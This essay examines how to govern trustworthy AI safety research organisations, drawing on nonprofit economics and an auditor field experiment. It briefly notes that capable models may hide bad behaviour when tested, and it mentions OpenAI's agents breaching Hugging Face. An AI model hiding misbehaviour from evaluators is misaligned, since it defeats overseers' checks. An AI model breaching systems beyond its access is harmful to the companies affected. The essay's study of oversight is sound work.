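# How to Design a New AI Safety Research Organisation That Can Be Trusted

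## What a safety research organisation must be trusted to do

AI safety research is the study of how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Some researchers test whether a model will help someone build a weapon, deceive its users, or behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. Others do work closer to engineering or mathematics, looking for designs that rule out certain failures in advance. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, have their own safety teams. The best-known labs are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Universities have research groups, and a few governments run institutes. A growing number of safety organisations, mostly nonprofits and small companies, are independent of the labs and do almost nothing but safety research or testing.

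Anyone who founds a safety research organisation has to decide who owns it, who sits on its board, who funds it and who can withhold its results. These decisions affect whether anyone should believe the research, because readers can check so little of it for themselves.

### The trouble with a clean result

Suppose an organisation tests a new model for dangerous behaviour and reports that it found none. The model may be safe, or the testers may have run only the easy tests. They may also have found something, and the paragraph about it was cut after a meeting with the company that supplied the model. The published report would look much the same in each case.

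*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) argues that safety claims are harder to check than the claims of most AI research, which shows that a system can do something and lets a sceptic rerun the benchmark. Safety researchers have to show that a system will not do something, even under conditions nobody has tried, and no finite set of tests can settle that for a system that accepts almost any input. A capable model may also hide bad behaviour during a test, so a pass is weaker evidence than it looks, even when researchers report it honestly.

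Outside checks are the usual remedy, but they seem to be rare. In a pilot, Navaie coded ten papers on alignment, the part of safety research that tries to keep AI systems' goals compatible with human values. None cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attack test of its central claim, and only one met the pilot's standard for complete reporting. With ten papers and one coder, this is weak evidence, and the 95% confidence interval for the share of papers citing such a check runs from zero to 27.8%. The measure is also harsh, because a paper can't cite a replication done after it is published. Nine of the ten papers did discuss their own limitations in some detail.

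Outsiders are worse off with the frontier labs' own models. The labs largely decide what gets assessed, who does the testing, who pays and what the public sees, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, provides an example in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. For this pilot, METR secured the right to publish an industry-wide report without the companies' approval, an improvement on earlier agreements. But any company could leave silently until it had approved the use of its non-public information, so readers would not know if one had left because it disliked where the findings were heading. Companies could also redact that information, and METR did not flag every redaction. METR wrote that it had not designed the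 pilot for "robust accountability".

Outsiders also cannot see much of what happens to the safety teams inside companies. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) reports that Meta disbanded its Responsible AI team, Microsoft eliminated its Ethics & Society division, and OpenAI reorganised its safety functions several times.

### Finding, reporting and doing no harm

People who rely on a safety organisation trust it to find the truth, to report the truth even when someone powerful objects, and to avoid adding to the danger through its own work. An organisation can succeed at one of these and fail at another. Designing one is hard because these responsibilities can require different rules.

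A safety research organisation needs access to the models it studies, as well as skill and effort. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model for testing to the UK government's AI Security Institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Without a right of access, even an institute with excellent staff, public money and no commercial interest may learn little about a model it cannot examine. Kalkar and colleagues raise a less obvious worry that the few qualified evaluators often share friends, employers and ideas about risk with the labs' own staff. Rules about ownership cannot stop independent evaluators from missing the same things as the labs if they have the same blind spots.

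Whether an organisation can report an unwelcome finding depends on who can edit the report. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed within days. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two unnamed people who said that by mid-October both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies were worried about trade secrets, which is reasonable because evaluators who work inside a lab see things its rivals would pay for. But the more access evaluators have, the more reason the lab has to read their drafts first. A rule that helps an organisation find the truth can therefore leave it less free to publish what it finds.

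The agreements that followed were mixed. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) promised that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. The evaluation company Apollo Research announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it had obtained the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI, which at least lets readers know what its evaluators could not examine. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that OpenAI's programme as a whole appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

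Safety researchers can do harm. They produce tests that show how to get hazardous biological information from a chatbot, methods for breaking safeguards, and sometimes training techniques that turn out to make models more capable. In an essay that UK AISI summarises, Canada's AI Safety Institute argues for maximum transparency about an evaluation's purpose and methods, but still wants evaluators to withhold sensitive biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber datasets and details of successful attacks on safeguards. An unlimited right to publish would protect honest reporting but also make those details available to anybody, while a broad power to withhold information would keep them safe but let a lab or a nervous director hide a bad result.

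One compromise is to allow redaction within limits. More than a hundred researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that accepts redaction if it is time-limited and protects only intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety. The exception for intellectual property is the weak point. One of the people who spoke to Reuters said that what labs regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. If the lab decides where the overlap lies, it could use the exception to withhold that information.

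### Bengio's 2023 proposal

*AI and Catastrophic Risk* (Bengio, 2023) was an early attempt to design for all of this at once. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, proposed a network of research labs spread across a coalition of democracies. Their only mission would be to defend humanity against "rogue" AIs, meaning powerful systems that pursue harmful goals whether or not any human intended them to. The labs would be nonprofit and independent of every government, though governments would provide most of the money. An umbrella organisation would coordinate them, set safety standards and perhaps pool computing power and part of the funding.

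The case against a for-profit company is that its investors expect revenue to grow, and safety can get in the way. Bengio points out that an AI that cannot act on its own is safer but has far fewer commercial uses. A company would also keep its discoveries from competitors, which slows everybody's work on defences. If one government controlled the lab, it might use the research for military or economic dominance, or against opponents at home, and even a well-behaved democracy may not stay that way. With several labs of similar strength, the others could respond if one fell into bad hands or built a dangerous system by accident. Bengio would negotiate the funding among several democracies at once so that they could jointly ban using the research for dominance or against domestic opponents, and would write that ban into the labs' own rules.

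Bengio would also keep the defensive methods confidential, because an attacker, human or machine, could read a published defence and design around it. This secrecy is the proposal's weakest point. The labs would be trying to build AI more capable than the rogue systems they feared, so they would be a serious hazard if anyone captured them, and most scientists could not inspect their work. Instead of publishing openly, the labs would share results with one another. That should catch honest mistakes, but it offers less protection against a secret that all the labs, or all their funders, would prefer to keep. The essay also gives more principles than rules for governing the labs, and it leaves open who would appoint or dismiss a lab's board. Bengio has since founded a single nonprofit, LawZero, to "prioritize safety over commercial imperatives" (*Introducing LawZero*).

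### The legal forms

Founders today choose among a handful of legal forms, and some combine two or more.

A nonprofit has no owners. It may take in more than it spends, but the law bars it from paying the surplus to the people who control it, a rule economists call the non-distribution constraint. A charity is a nonprofit whose purposes the law recognises as serving the public, which usually brings tax relief and some official supervision. New projects often begin under fiscal sponsorship instead, in which an existing charity houses the project within its own legal entity, receives donations for it and is legally responsible for it, usually in return for a share of the income. This is quick to arrange, but the sponsor, not the founders, has final authority over the project.

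A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. Apollo Research moved from a fiscal sponsor to a PBC in January 2026, arguing that a nonprofit would struggle to meet growing demand for its work (Apollo Research, 2026). A purpose trust, which is rarer, has trustees who hold property or powers to serve a stated aim rather than named beneficiaries, as in an ordinary trust. It can hold shares in a company or the right to choose its directors.

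A university unit is normally not a separate legal entity; the university employs its staff, signs its contracts and can close it. A government institute belongs to a ministry or agency, and ministers can usually change its remit. The British institute began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and its mandate shifted twice in 15 months, from broad AI safety towards national security, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026).

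*Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, Weiss's legal study of OpenAI and Anthropic, argues that the choice of legal form settles less than founders tend to hope. It notes that directors of an ordinary Delaware company may already put safety first if they can plausibly say it serves shareholders in the long run, and that courts rarely second-guess them. Even someone who holds a control right, meaning the power to make a decision such as appointing a director, can often be swayed by whoever supplies the money, computing power or know-how. OpenAI's board had the right to dismiss Altman and did so in November 2023. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) recounts that he was back within a week, after nearly 670 of about 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft.

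Weiss is writing about companies that raise huge amounts of venture capital. A research charity with twenty staff has no such investors, but it has a few large donors and may need a lab's permission to study the lab's models, so the point about informal power still applies.

### Eight governance features

Examining an organisation's particular rules is therefore more useful than relying on its label, and eight of those rules matter most.

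1. **Who may receive the surplus.** In a nonprofit, nobody who controls it may; in a PBC, the shareholders may. A company can also cap its investors' returns, as OpenAI once did. Weiss doubts that caps restrain the investors who matter most, because large technology companies often invest to get early access to the technology.

2. **Who appoints and removes the board.** Venture investors usually ask for seats, and with enough of the shares they can control the whole board, as Fan and Nguyen explain. Apollo Research reserves "mission seats" for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission first. It began with one such seat on a board of three, which is enough to object but not to decide.

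3. **Who pays.** What counts is whether the payer also picks the researchers, and whether the money continues after a finding the payer dislikes. A lab that can shop around among evaluators gives each of them a reason to be lenient. Money pressure can also work slowly, through mission drift, the gradual movement of an organisation away from its founding purpose.

4. **Who can stop publication.** A lab, a funder, a university, a minister or the organisation's own director might have this power. A right to delay a report or to strike out passages can do the same job as a veto.

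5. **How the organisation obtains models and computing power.** Model access means permission to use or inspect a lab's models, including unreleased ones. The terms vary a good deal: at OpenAI, Apollo Research has six people for four months, while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay. In Britain no mechanism obliges anyone to tell Parliament or the public when a lab refuses the government institute access before a model's release, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out.

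6. **How the organisation protects staff who dissent.** Researchers may be the only people who know that a result is missing from a report. Their protection depends on their contracts, on what they have promised to keep secret, on who can dismiss them and on whether they can reach the board directly. The AI Evaluator Forum letter calls for similar protection for whole organisations, including against retaliatory lawsuits.

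7. **Who can change the rules, and where the assets then go.** Every other safeguard lasts only until someone with the power to amend it does so. An asset lock keeps property tied to the organisation's purpose through a sale, conversion or closure. Short of that, a fair price helps: when Apollo Research became a company, it bought intellectual property from the nonprofit at a value set by an outside firm.

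8. **Who can enforce the mission in court.** For an American charity this is mainly the state attorney general, which is why critics of OpenAI's planned change of form wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in April 2025. In a PBC it is generally the shareholders, who may be the people with the least wish to sue. Weiss considers lawsuits of this kind a remote prospect in venture-backed start-ups anyway, because Silicon Valley frowns on them.

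A weakness in one of these features can offset a strength in another. An unconditional grant does little for an evaluator if its only source of models can veto its report. Strong publication rights are worth less if the board that must use them answers to the company under study. Each feature also matters more for some of the three kinds of trust than for others. Model access matters most for finding the truth, for example, while a ban on distributing profits does not by itself stop a careless team from publishing a dangerous method.

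### Why the question is pressing in 2026

Founders are making these choices now, and some will be hard to reverse. RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, is a new nonprofit led by researchers from cryptography and other fields who want AI systems with safety guarantees built in from the start. Apollo Research has just rewritten its constitution. Demand for outside testing is also rising. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside organisations, and an Illinois law will require large frontier developers to undergo annual third-party audits from 2028. Redwood Research, the nonprofit that investigated a breach of the model-hosting company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, runs on a $36 million grant. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that the next wave of such funding is on hold until AI companies list on the stock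 market. Some of the organisations that are supposed to judge the labs without fear may therefore soon depend on donors whose wealth is tied to the labs' share prices. They will find it easier to agree rules about this before the money arrives.

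## Economic theory: how giving up profit can make a promise believable

Founders who choose a nonprofit give up the chance to get rich from it. Some don't care much about money. Economists have been more interested in those who do, and argue that a nonprofit can win customers and donors who would not trust a company, because giving up profit makes its promises believable. This explanation depends on several conditions, and safety research meets only some of them.

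### Contract failure

The legal scholar Henry Hansmann set out the standard account in the *Yale Law Journal* in 1980. When buyers can't tell whether a seller has done the work it promised, an owner who keeps every dollar saved has a reason to break the promise. Hansmann called this problem contract failure. *Assessing the "Contract Failure" Explanation for Nonprofit Organizations and Their Tax-Exempt Status* illustrates it with a donor who pays for famine relief abroad and can't see whether the food arrives, and a family that pays for nursing care and sees only a little of it. The people who run a nonprofit aren't allowed to keep the money they save, so they gain less by skimping, and buyers who can't judge quality should prefer to deal with them.

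*Reforming Nonprofit Corporation Law* (Hansmann, 1981) gives three kinds of example: payments on behalf of a third party, public goods and complex personal services. Safety research resembles the first two. A foundation pays for tests whose results mostly benefit other people, and those people benefit whether or not they contributed. The foundation also has difficulty checking the work. When food aid goes missing, hungry people may complain, but when a researcher skips a test, nobody feels an immediate loss that would prompt a complaint.

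The argument is stronger for gifts than for sales. In a 1981 reply to a critic, Hansmann stressed that contract failure is much weaker for the services that nonprofits typically sell than for those they provide with donations. *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* goes further, arguing that the idea applies only to donors, because nonprofits built to serve customers solve a different problem. The distinction matters for safety organisations because some rely on grants while others sell evaluations to the labs.

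### A founder who gains by choosing a nonprofit

*Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) turns Hansmann's argument into a small mathematical model. A founder first decides whether to set up an ordinary firm or a nonprofit. Buyers then pay a price, P, before the founder chooses the quality, q, of what they receive. Buyers can't sue over poor quality because no court can verify it. Hansmann had stressed buyers' ignorance of quality, but in this model they may know the work was shoddy and still be unable to prove it.

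The model is easiest to follow with numbers. Suppose that work of quality q costs q²/2 to produce, and that ideal work has a quality of 4. The founder's payoff is then:

d(P − q²/2) − b(4 − q)

The first part is the surplus multiplied by d, the value of a dollar of surplus to the founder. In a firm d is 1, because the founder takes the money home. In a nonprofit d is lower, because the founder can enjoy the surplus only indirectly, through nicer offices, longer holidays or an easier job. The second part is the penalty for falling short of ideal quality. How much the founder minds this, whether out of conscience or for fear of a bad reputation, is measured by b.

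The buyers have already paid when the founder chooses q, so P doesn't affect the choice. A little more quality costs the founder d × q in surplus per unit and reduces guilt or embarrassment by b. The founder improves the work until these are equal, at q = b/d, so a lower d leads to better work.

Buyers can do the same calculation before they pay. Suppose they will pay 3 for each unit of quality they expect. The founder's b is 2, and a dollar inside the nonprofit is worth 50 cents to the founder.

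| | Firm (d = 1) | Nonprofit (d = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Quality the founder will choose (b/d) | 2 | 4 |
| Price buyers will pay (3q) | 6 | 12 |
| Cost of the work (q²/2) | 2 | 8 |
| Surplus | 4 | 4 |
| Value of the surplus to the founder | 4 | 2 |
| Penalty for falling short | 4 | 0 |
| Founder's payoff | 0 | 2 |

The founder has the same conscience and the same liking for money in both columns, but does better in the nonprofit. The founder of a for-profit firm could promise quality 4, but nobody would believe it, because after the sale they would do better by delivering 2.

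The nonprofit's advantage depends on buyers' willingness to pay for quality. If they paid 12 whatever quality they expected, the founder would get 6 from the firm and only 2 from the nonprofit. Large profits also favour the firm. If both prices in the table were 4 higher, the founder would do equally well with either form. If they were higher still, the firm would be better, because the nonprofit's founder enjoys only half of the extra. Glaeser and Shleifer therefore expect very profitable businesses to be firms. A founder who chooses a nonprofit before there is anything to sell, as OpenAI's founders did in 2015, may find the choice much more expensive later.

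### What the legal form cannot do

If b is zero, quality is zero in both forms. The ban on distributing profit reduces what founders lose by acting on whatever concern for quality they already have, but it gives no such concern to founders who lack it. Reputation is one source of that concern, and it may be weak in safety research, because bad work damages a reputation only when somebody discovers it and outside checks on safety claims seem to be rare. Where checks are few, quality depends much more on founders' conscience. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Relational Sanctions against Non-Profit Organizations* (2014) argues that strong enough reputational penalties should, in theory, secure good quality from any legal form.

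The promise also fails if the founder can take it back. Suppose the nonprofit's founder collects the 12 and then converts to a firm before doing the work. Quality drops to 2, and the founder's payoff is 12 − 2 − 4 = 6, against 2 for staying a nonprofit. Buyers who expect this will pay only 6, so the nonprofit loses its advantage. Glaeser and Shleifer thought American law made the commitment fairly credible because it restricts what a converted firm may do with the money, though they noted some abuses. This is the economic case for a founder to adopt an asset lock. Without one, sensible donors should give less from the start, even if the founder never converts.

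*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) disputes the whole approach. It argues that managers can benefit from poor work by taking life easier as well as by pocketing money, so managers of both firms and nonprofits will cheat. In the example, suppose q²/2 represents the founder's own time and effort rather than money spent. The founder bears all of it whatever the legal form, so quality is 2 in both the firm and the nonprofit. Nonprofit status improves quality only when cutting corners saves money. In safety research, some shortcuts do save money, such as hiring fewer testers or buying less computing power. Others save the director an unpleasant argument with a lab, and a ban on distributing profit does nothing to prevent those.

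The article also argues that the nonprofit form does not reliably signal good character. Glaeser and Shleifer had suggested that it could, because people who care about quality lose less by giving up profit. Take a cynic with a b of zero, in a market where buyers expect quality 4 from nonprofits and 2 from firms. As a firm, the cynic takes 6, delivers nothing and keeps it all. As a nonprofit, the cynic takes 12 but has to spend it on perks, which at 50 cents in the dollar are worth 6, so pretending brings no gain. If the cynic values perks at 60 cents in the dollar, they are worth 7.2 and the cynic does better by pretending. So the nonprofit form deters cynics who mainly want cash much better than those who want a nice institute to run.

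There are also exceptions in the other direction. *The Organization of Social Enterprise* (2026) cites Compartamos and BancoSol, for-profit lenders that helped extend credit to people in developing countries without any ban on distributing profits. They are evidence against the view that the ban is essential, but less of a problem for the model, because it predicts that a founder with a high enough b will do good work in a for-profit firm too.

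### Why donors should prefer a nonprofit

Donors are worse placed than customers, since they usually can't take their money back or switch to a competitor. Glaeser and Shleifer extend the model to a donor who wants better quality but can only make a general gift. If the gift goes to a firm, the founder keeps the money and chooses the same q as before. If it goes to a nonprofit, it pays for more perks, and the value of extra perks to the founder falls faster than the value of extra cash. As the founder values extra surplus less, d falls and quality rises.

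Any other income also lowers d, so in the model the donor gives a dollar less for each dollar the organisation gets elsewhere. Glaeser and Shleifer mention City Year, an American national service organisation that struggled to find private donors early on, apparently because it already had substantial public money. They also suggest that some rich nonprofits keep themselves short of cash so that new gifts still make a difference. A safety organisation that adds a government contract or paid evaluations to its grants may therefore gain less than it expects. However, the one-for-one figure comes from a model with a single donor, and studies of American charities find that public money displaces only part of private giving.

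### Leaving scientists alone

A research organisation also makes promises to its scientists, and the most valuable may be that nobody will tell them what to work on. Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008), in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, ask when an organisation should make that promise. They model research as a chain of steps that pays off only if every step succeeds. At each step, a scientist can take a practical approach that may lead to the next step, or an alternative that is more fun but leads nowhere. Scientists learn which approach they prefer only when they see the problem.

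A university lets scientists choose their approach and pays them the basic wage, R. With probability α, a scientist prefers the practical approach, which succeeds with probability p and is worth V if it does. The expected payoff from freedom is therefore αpV − R. A firm always orders the scientist to take the practical approach. Scientists need an extra z to accept work they would not have chosen, so the firm must add (1 − α)z to the wage, and its expected payoff is pV − R − (1 − α)z. This exceeds the university's payoff by (1 − α)(pV − z), so direction is better than freedom when pV is greater than z and worse when it is smaller.

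Suppose that R is $100,000, z is $400,000, α is 0.75 and p is 0.5. The firm then has to pay $200,000, twice the university wage.

| Stage | Value of success (V) | Expected value (pV) | Payoff with freedom | Payoff with direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | $360,000 | $180,000 | $35,000 | −$20,000 |
| Break-even | $800,000 | $400,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Late | $4,000,000 | $2,000,000 | $1,400,000 | $1,800,000 |

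Success at an early stage of research is worth little because so many later steps can still fail. No firm would fund the work at that stage, and it is better to hire low-paid scientists who sometimes work on something else than higher-paid ones who follow instructions. Near the end, a wasted year costs far more than the extra wages, so it makes sense to pay for scientists who follow instructions.

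The wage gap in this example is larger than any researchers have measured. Aghion and colleagues cite a study of biologists with several job offers, which found that jobs with more scientific freedom paid roughly 20–30% less. They suspect the true gap is larger, because scientists who would never take a company job don't appear in such data.

Some companies also promise their scientists freedom. Aghion and colleagues mention 3M and Google, which apparently let certain employees spend a day a week on their own ideas. But managers can withdraw this freedom, and they have more reason to do so as the payoff gets closer. In the example, being able to give orders is worth $45,000 at the early stage and $500,000 at the late one, before counting wages. University administrators don't share in the profits, so they have little reason to supervise closely at either stage, which makes their promise of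 freedom credible. By contrast, a safety team inside a frontier lab should expect plenty of freedom while its work is far from any product and much less just before a release.

Directing research also narrows it. In an extended version of the model, the alternative approach sometimes opens up new lines of research, and a firm shuts these down because they are too far from paying off. The paper cites a study of 49 venture-backed companies in which only one changed its main line of business, but calls this evidence suggestive at best.

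The value of successful safety research is mostly public, so a firm's managers may efficiently direct scientists towards the wrong target. The rule still helps if V stands for reduced risk instead. A group looking for new designs that rule out certain failures is at an early stage, so it makes sense to place it in a university or a nonprofit that gives it a lot of freedom. Testing a finished model in the weeks before its release is late-stage work. Somebody has to run the dull tests and repeat other people's tests, and researchers who are free to choose may all prefer something more interesting. An organisation that does both kinds of work probably needs different rules for each.

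### Amoral drift

A founder may choose well and then sell, retire or lose a vote. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, Hart and Zingales (2017) show how a company can then abandon its principles through what they call "amoral drift", even if most of its shareholders share those principles.

In their example, a company can make $100 without polluting, or $150 while causing $60 of damage to other people. The clean option is better for society because it is worth $100, while the polluting option is worth $90 after subtracting the damage. Shareholders will vote for the clean option if they give the damage more than five-sixths of the weight they give their own money. A bidder who cares only about money then offers $120 for the company and announces that, if the bid succeeds, anyone who refused will have to sell at $110. Each shareholder is too small to affect the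 result. If the bid succeeds, those who accepted get $120 instead of $110. If it fails, they still get $120 and can buy back in at $100. So everybody sells, including people who would have voted against the bidder's plans, and the bidder pollutes and gains $30, the $150 profit minus the $120 paid for the company.

An idealist who wanted to clean up a dirty company would have to pay $150 for something that would then be worth $100. Takeovers therefore push companies only towards being dirty.

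Hart and Zingales acknowledge that this version of the story is out of date. American courts have made such two-price offers very difficult, hostile bids are rare, and common defences force a bidder to win a vote first. Hart and Zingales think some drift survives because boards wrongly believe they have a legal duty to maximise the share price. Their later paper, *The New Corporate Governance* (2022), describes a sharp rise in shareholders pressing companies on environmental and social questions, sometimes at the expense of market value, so shareholders can also push companies in the opposite direction.

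The 2017 paper describes several ways a founder can protect a company's mission. A mission statement in the company's charter is weak because courts defer to boards, and the paper gives this as a reason to doubt that benefit corporations will achieve much. Special voting shares keep the founder in control but create other governance problems. A board that chooses its own successors works well in charitable foundations, with exceptions such as the Ford Foundation, where later boards betrayed the founder's wishes. In a company, the same arrangement can protect incompetent managers. The founder can also give a large block of shares to a foundation, as happened at the Danish brewer Carlsberg. Another option is to require shareholder votes on matters of principle, which works if enough shareholders agree with the founder.

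OpenAI and Anthropic are not listed companies open to hostile bids, so the original mechanism does not apply to them. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that they will drift anyway. Both companies shielded their boards from ordinary shareholders, but they also gave a share of future profits to two groups they cannot do without, scarce researchers and the technology giants that supply their computing power. The chapter calls these people and firms "superstakeholders". They can threaten to leave or to withhold something vital, which gives them more power than a vote would. In 2023, for example, OpenAI's employees threatened to quit.

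A research nonprofit has no shares, so nobody can buy it out and its staff cannot hold equity in it. But its staff can hold equity in an AI lab or hope to work for one, and a rule against distributing the nonprofit's profits does not cover money from another company.

### Outsiders with control of a start-up

Weiss uses the term "aligned structuring" for attempts to divide a start-up's control and profits so that the public interest comes before profit. Founders and investors normally share control. Besides their board seats, investors often hold vetoes over important decisions, partly because founders know much more about the technology than investors do. An aligned start-up gives some of this control to outsiders with no financial stake, whom Weiss calls alignment stewards.

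Weiss also sees a risk that stewards will lack expertise, besides giving way to informal pressure. A company can do something dangerous because its directors preferred profit or because they did not understand the danger. Stewards address the first problem but may make the second worse, since they usually know less about the product than the founders do. A safety research organisation can reduce this risk by putting safety researchers on its board, although people with the right expertise often have close ties to the labs.

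Caps on profit can also backfire. An investor who cares only about average returns will turn down a sure 60 for an even chance of 200 or nothing, because the gamble is worth 100 on average. If returns are capped at 100, the gamble is worth only 50, and the same investor takes the sure 60. Weiss worries that capped investors will reject costly safety work that would pay off only in the distant future. This seems right when caution is the long-term gamble, but when the gamble is to rush out a risky model, the cap pushes the investor towards caution.

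The drawbacks of aligned structuring fall mainly on companies that need venture capital. Most start-ups fail, and investors rely on a few enormous successes to pay for the rest, so they dislike caps on the returns from those successes. They also dislike unfamiliar legal forms. Weiss cites a study that counted 707 investments in Delaware PBCs between 2013 and 2019, while venture capitalists made about 50,000 investments overall. Weiss also points out that founders can write vetoes into the charter of an ordinary company. These are good reasons for the typical AI start-up to avoid an elaborate structure. A research organisation with modest needs and no venture investors has much less to lose by adopting one.

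### How well the models fit safety research

A nonprofit cannot sell shares, which makes it very hard to fund the training of frontier models. OpenAI had to create for-profit subsidiaries to raise the equity it needed. A safety organisation spends most of its money on staff and some computing power, so grants may be enough, but it has no investors to monitor its managers. Hwang and Lund, in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (2025), argue that a shared purpose can replace some of that monitoring, since employees who believe in the work need less watching. This is plausible in AI safety, where many people took their jobs because they worry about AI. But employees who share a purpose may also be less likely to notice when it has led the organisation astray.

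The models give too little weight to most of the things a nonprofit's managers can still want. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, a founder who can't take the profit home spends it on perks, which are a poor substitute. Prestige and growth may be a very good substitute. In the earlier example, a director who values a dollar spent on expanding the institute at 90 cents will choose quality 2.2, hardly better than the firm's 2. Glaeser and Shleifer suggest a board of people who have no use for the perks, ideally donors. This works better for perks like office furniture than for prestige, because a donor may also enjoy being associated with a large and famous institute.

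The hardest problem is that much safety research has no buyer who wants to know the truth. The public needs honest evaluations but does not pay for them. If a foundation pays, the case for a nonprofit is strong, provided the foundation wants good research. If the lab being evaluated pays, it may prefer a lenient report. Suppose the lab will cut next year's contract by 1 for every unit of quality in this year's evaluation. The founder then stops improving the work earlier, at q = b/d − 1. Quality falls from 2 to 1 in the firm and from 4 to 3 in the nonprofit. The nonprofit still does much better work because its founder has less use for the money the lab is threatening to withhold.

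Glaeser and Shleifer give the example of the Gemological Institute of America, a nonprofit that certifies diamonds. They presume that it is a nonprofit partly to assure buyers that sellers cannot easily corrupt it. An evaluator of AI models could make the same case for itself, as long as it can afford to lose a client. If it needs next year's contract to pay salaries, its director has more at stake than perks, and a client's threat to withhold the contract may be as effective against a nonprofit as against a firm.

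## Experiments and surveys on who is believed and who reports honestly

An evaluator that needs next year's contract has a reason to go easy on its client. A field experiment in India measured how often inspectors went easy on their clients, and how much their behaviour improved under different rules. Other experiments and many surveys measure whom people believe. Founders need both kinds of evidence because people's trust in an organisation may not match how trustworthy it is.

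### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. As safeguards, the state's High Court barred audit firms from serving a plant for more than three years in a row, required audit teams to renew their certificates every two years, and allowed the regulator to strike off auditors who filed false reports.

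Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that these safeguards had largely failed. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Presumably some auditors skipped some of the measurements.

The researchers worked with the regulator on all 473 plants that needed this kind of audit in two industrial regions. For two years they put about half the plants, chosen at random, under new rules:

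1. The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
2. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund and nothing from the plant.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

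Towards the end, the colleges also took surprise readings at some of the plants under the old rules. Auditors at these plants had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. They tended to choose numbers just below it, which would satisfy the regulator without looking too good. The pattern is clearest for particles in boiler smoke, where auditors under the old rules reported 7% of plants over the limit and the colleges found 59% over it.

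| Share of smoke readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors' reports | Colleges' rechecks |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 73% | 19% |
| New rules | 39% | 14% |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80% across all pollutants. Some cheating appears to have continued, given the gap between 39% and 14%.

The new rules made the same firms report more honestly, rather than simply attracting more honest auditors. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at the plants under the new rules. Economic models of nonprofits give a lot of weight to the founder's conscience. The Gujarat firms' consciences were presumably much the same under both systems, yet the firms were far more truthful when someone other than the plant paid them and checked their work. They did so without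 becoming nonprofits, although the experiment had no nonprofit auditors for comparison.

Plants under the new rules responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old rules. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants and from wastewater. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator saving its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. Part of the average difference also comes from a few very dirty plants under the old rules. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though the researchers had good reasons to think those readings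 were genuine.

Nobody can say which of the four changes produced the effect, because every plant in the treatment group got all four and the sample was too small to test each one separately. The changes probably also depend on one another. Without rechecks, an auditor can keep the higher fee without doing a more careful audit. If plants still choose their auditors, those known for leniency will win business even with rechecks. And an auditor assigned at random can't do the job properly for half of what it costs.

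Reported pollution under the new rules rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the accuracy bonus began, while reports under the old rules stayed flat. This suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing, so something else could have changed that season. A founder who copies only the cheapest part, such as a flat fee, can't count on getting a quarter of the benefit.

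### When readers distrust the funder

Honest reports do little good if readers dismiss them. *A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures* (Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues, 2012) tested this with American specialists in internal medicine. Of the 503 doctors approached, 269 took part. Each read summaries of trials of three invented drugs, knowing that the trials were not real. The researchers randomly varied the quality of each trial, through features such as size, dropout rate and length of follow-up, and separately varied what the summary disclosed about funding.

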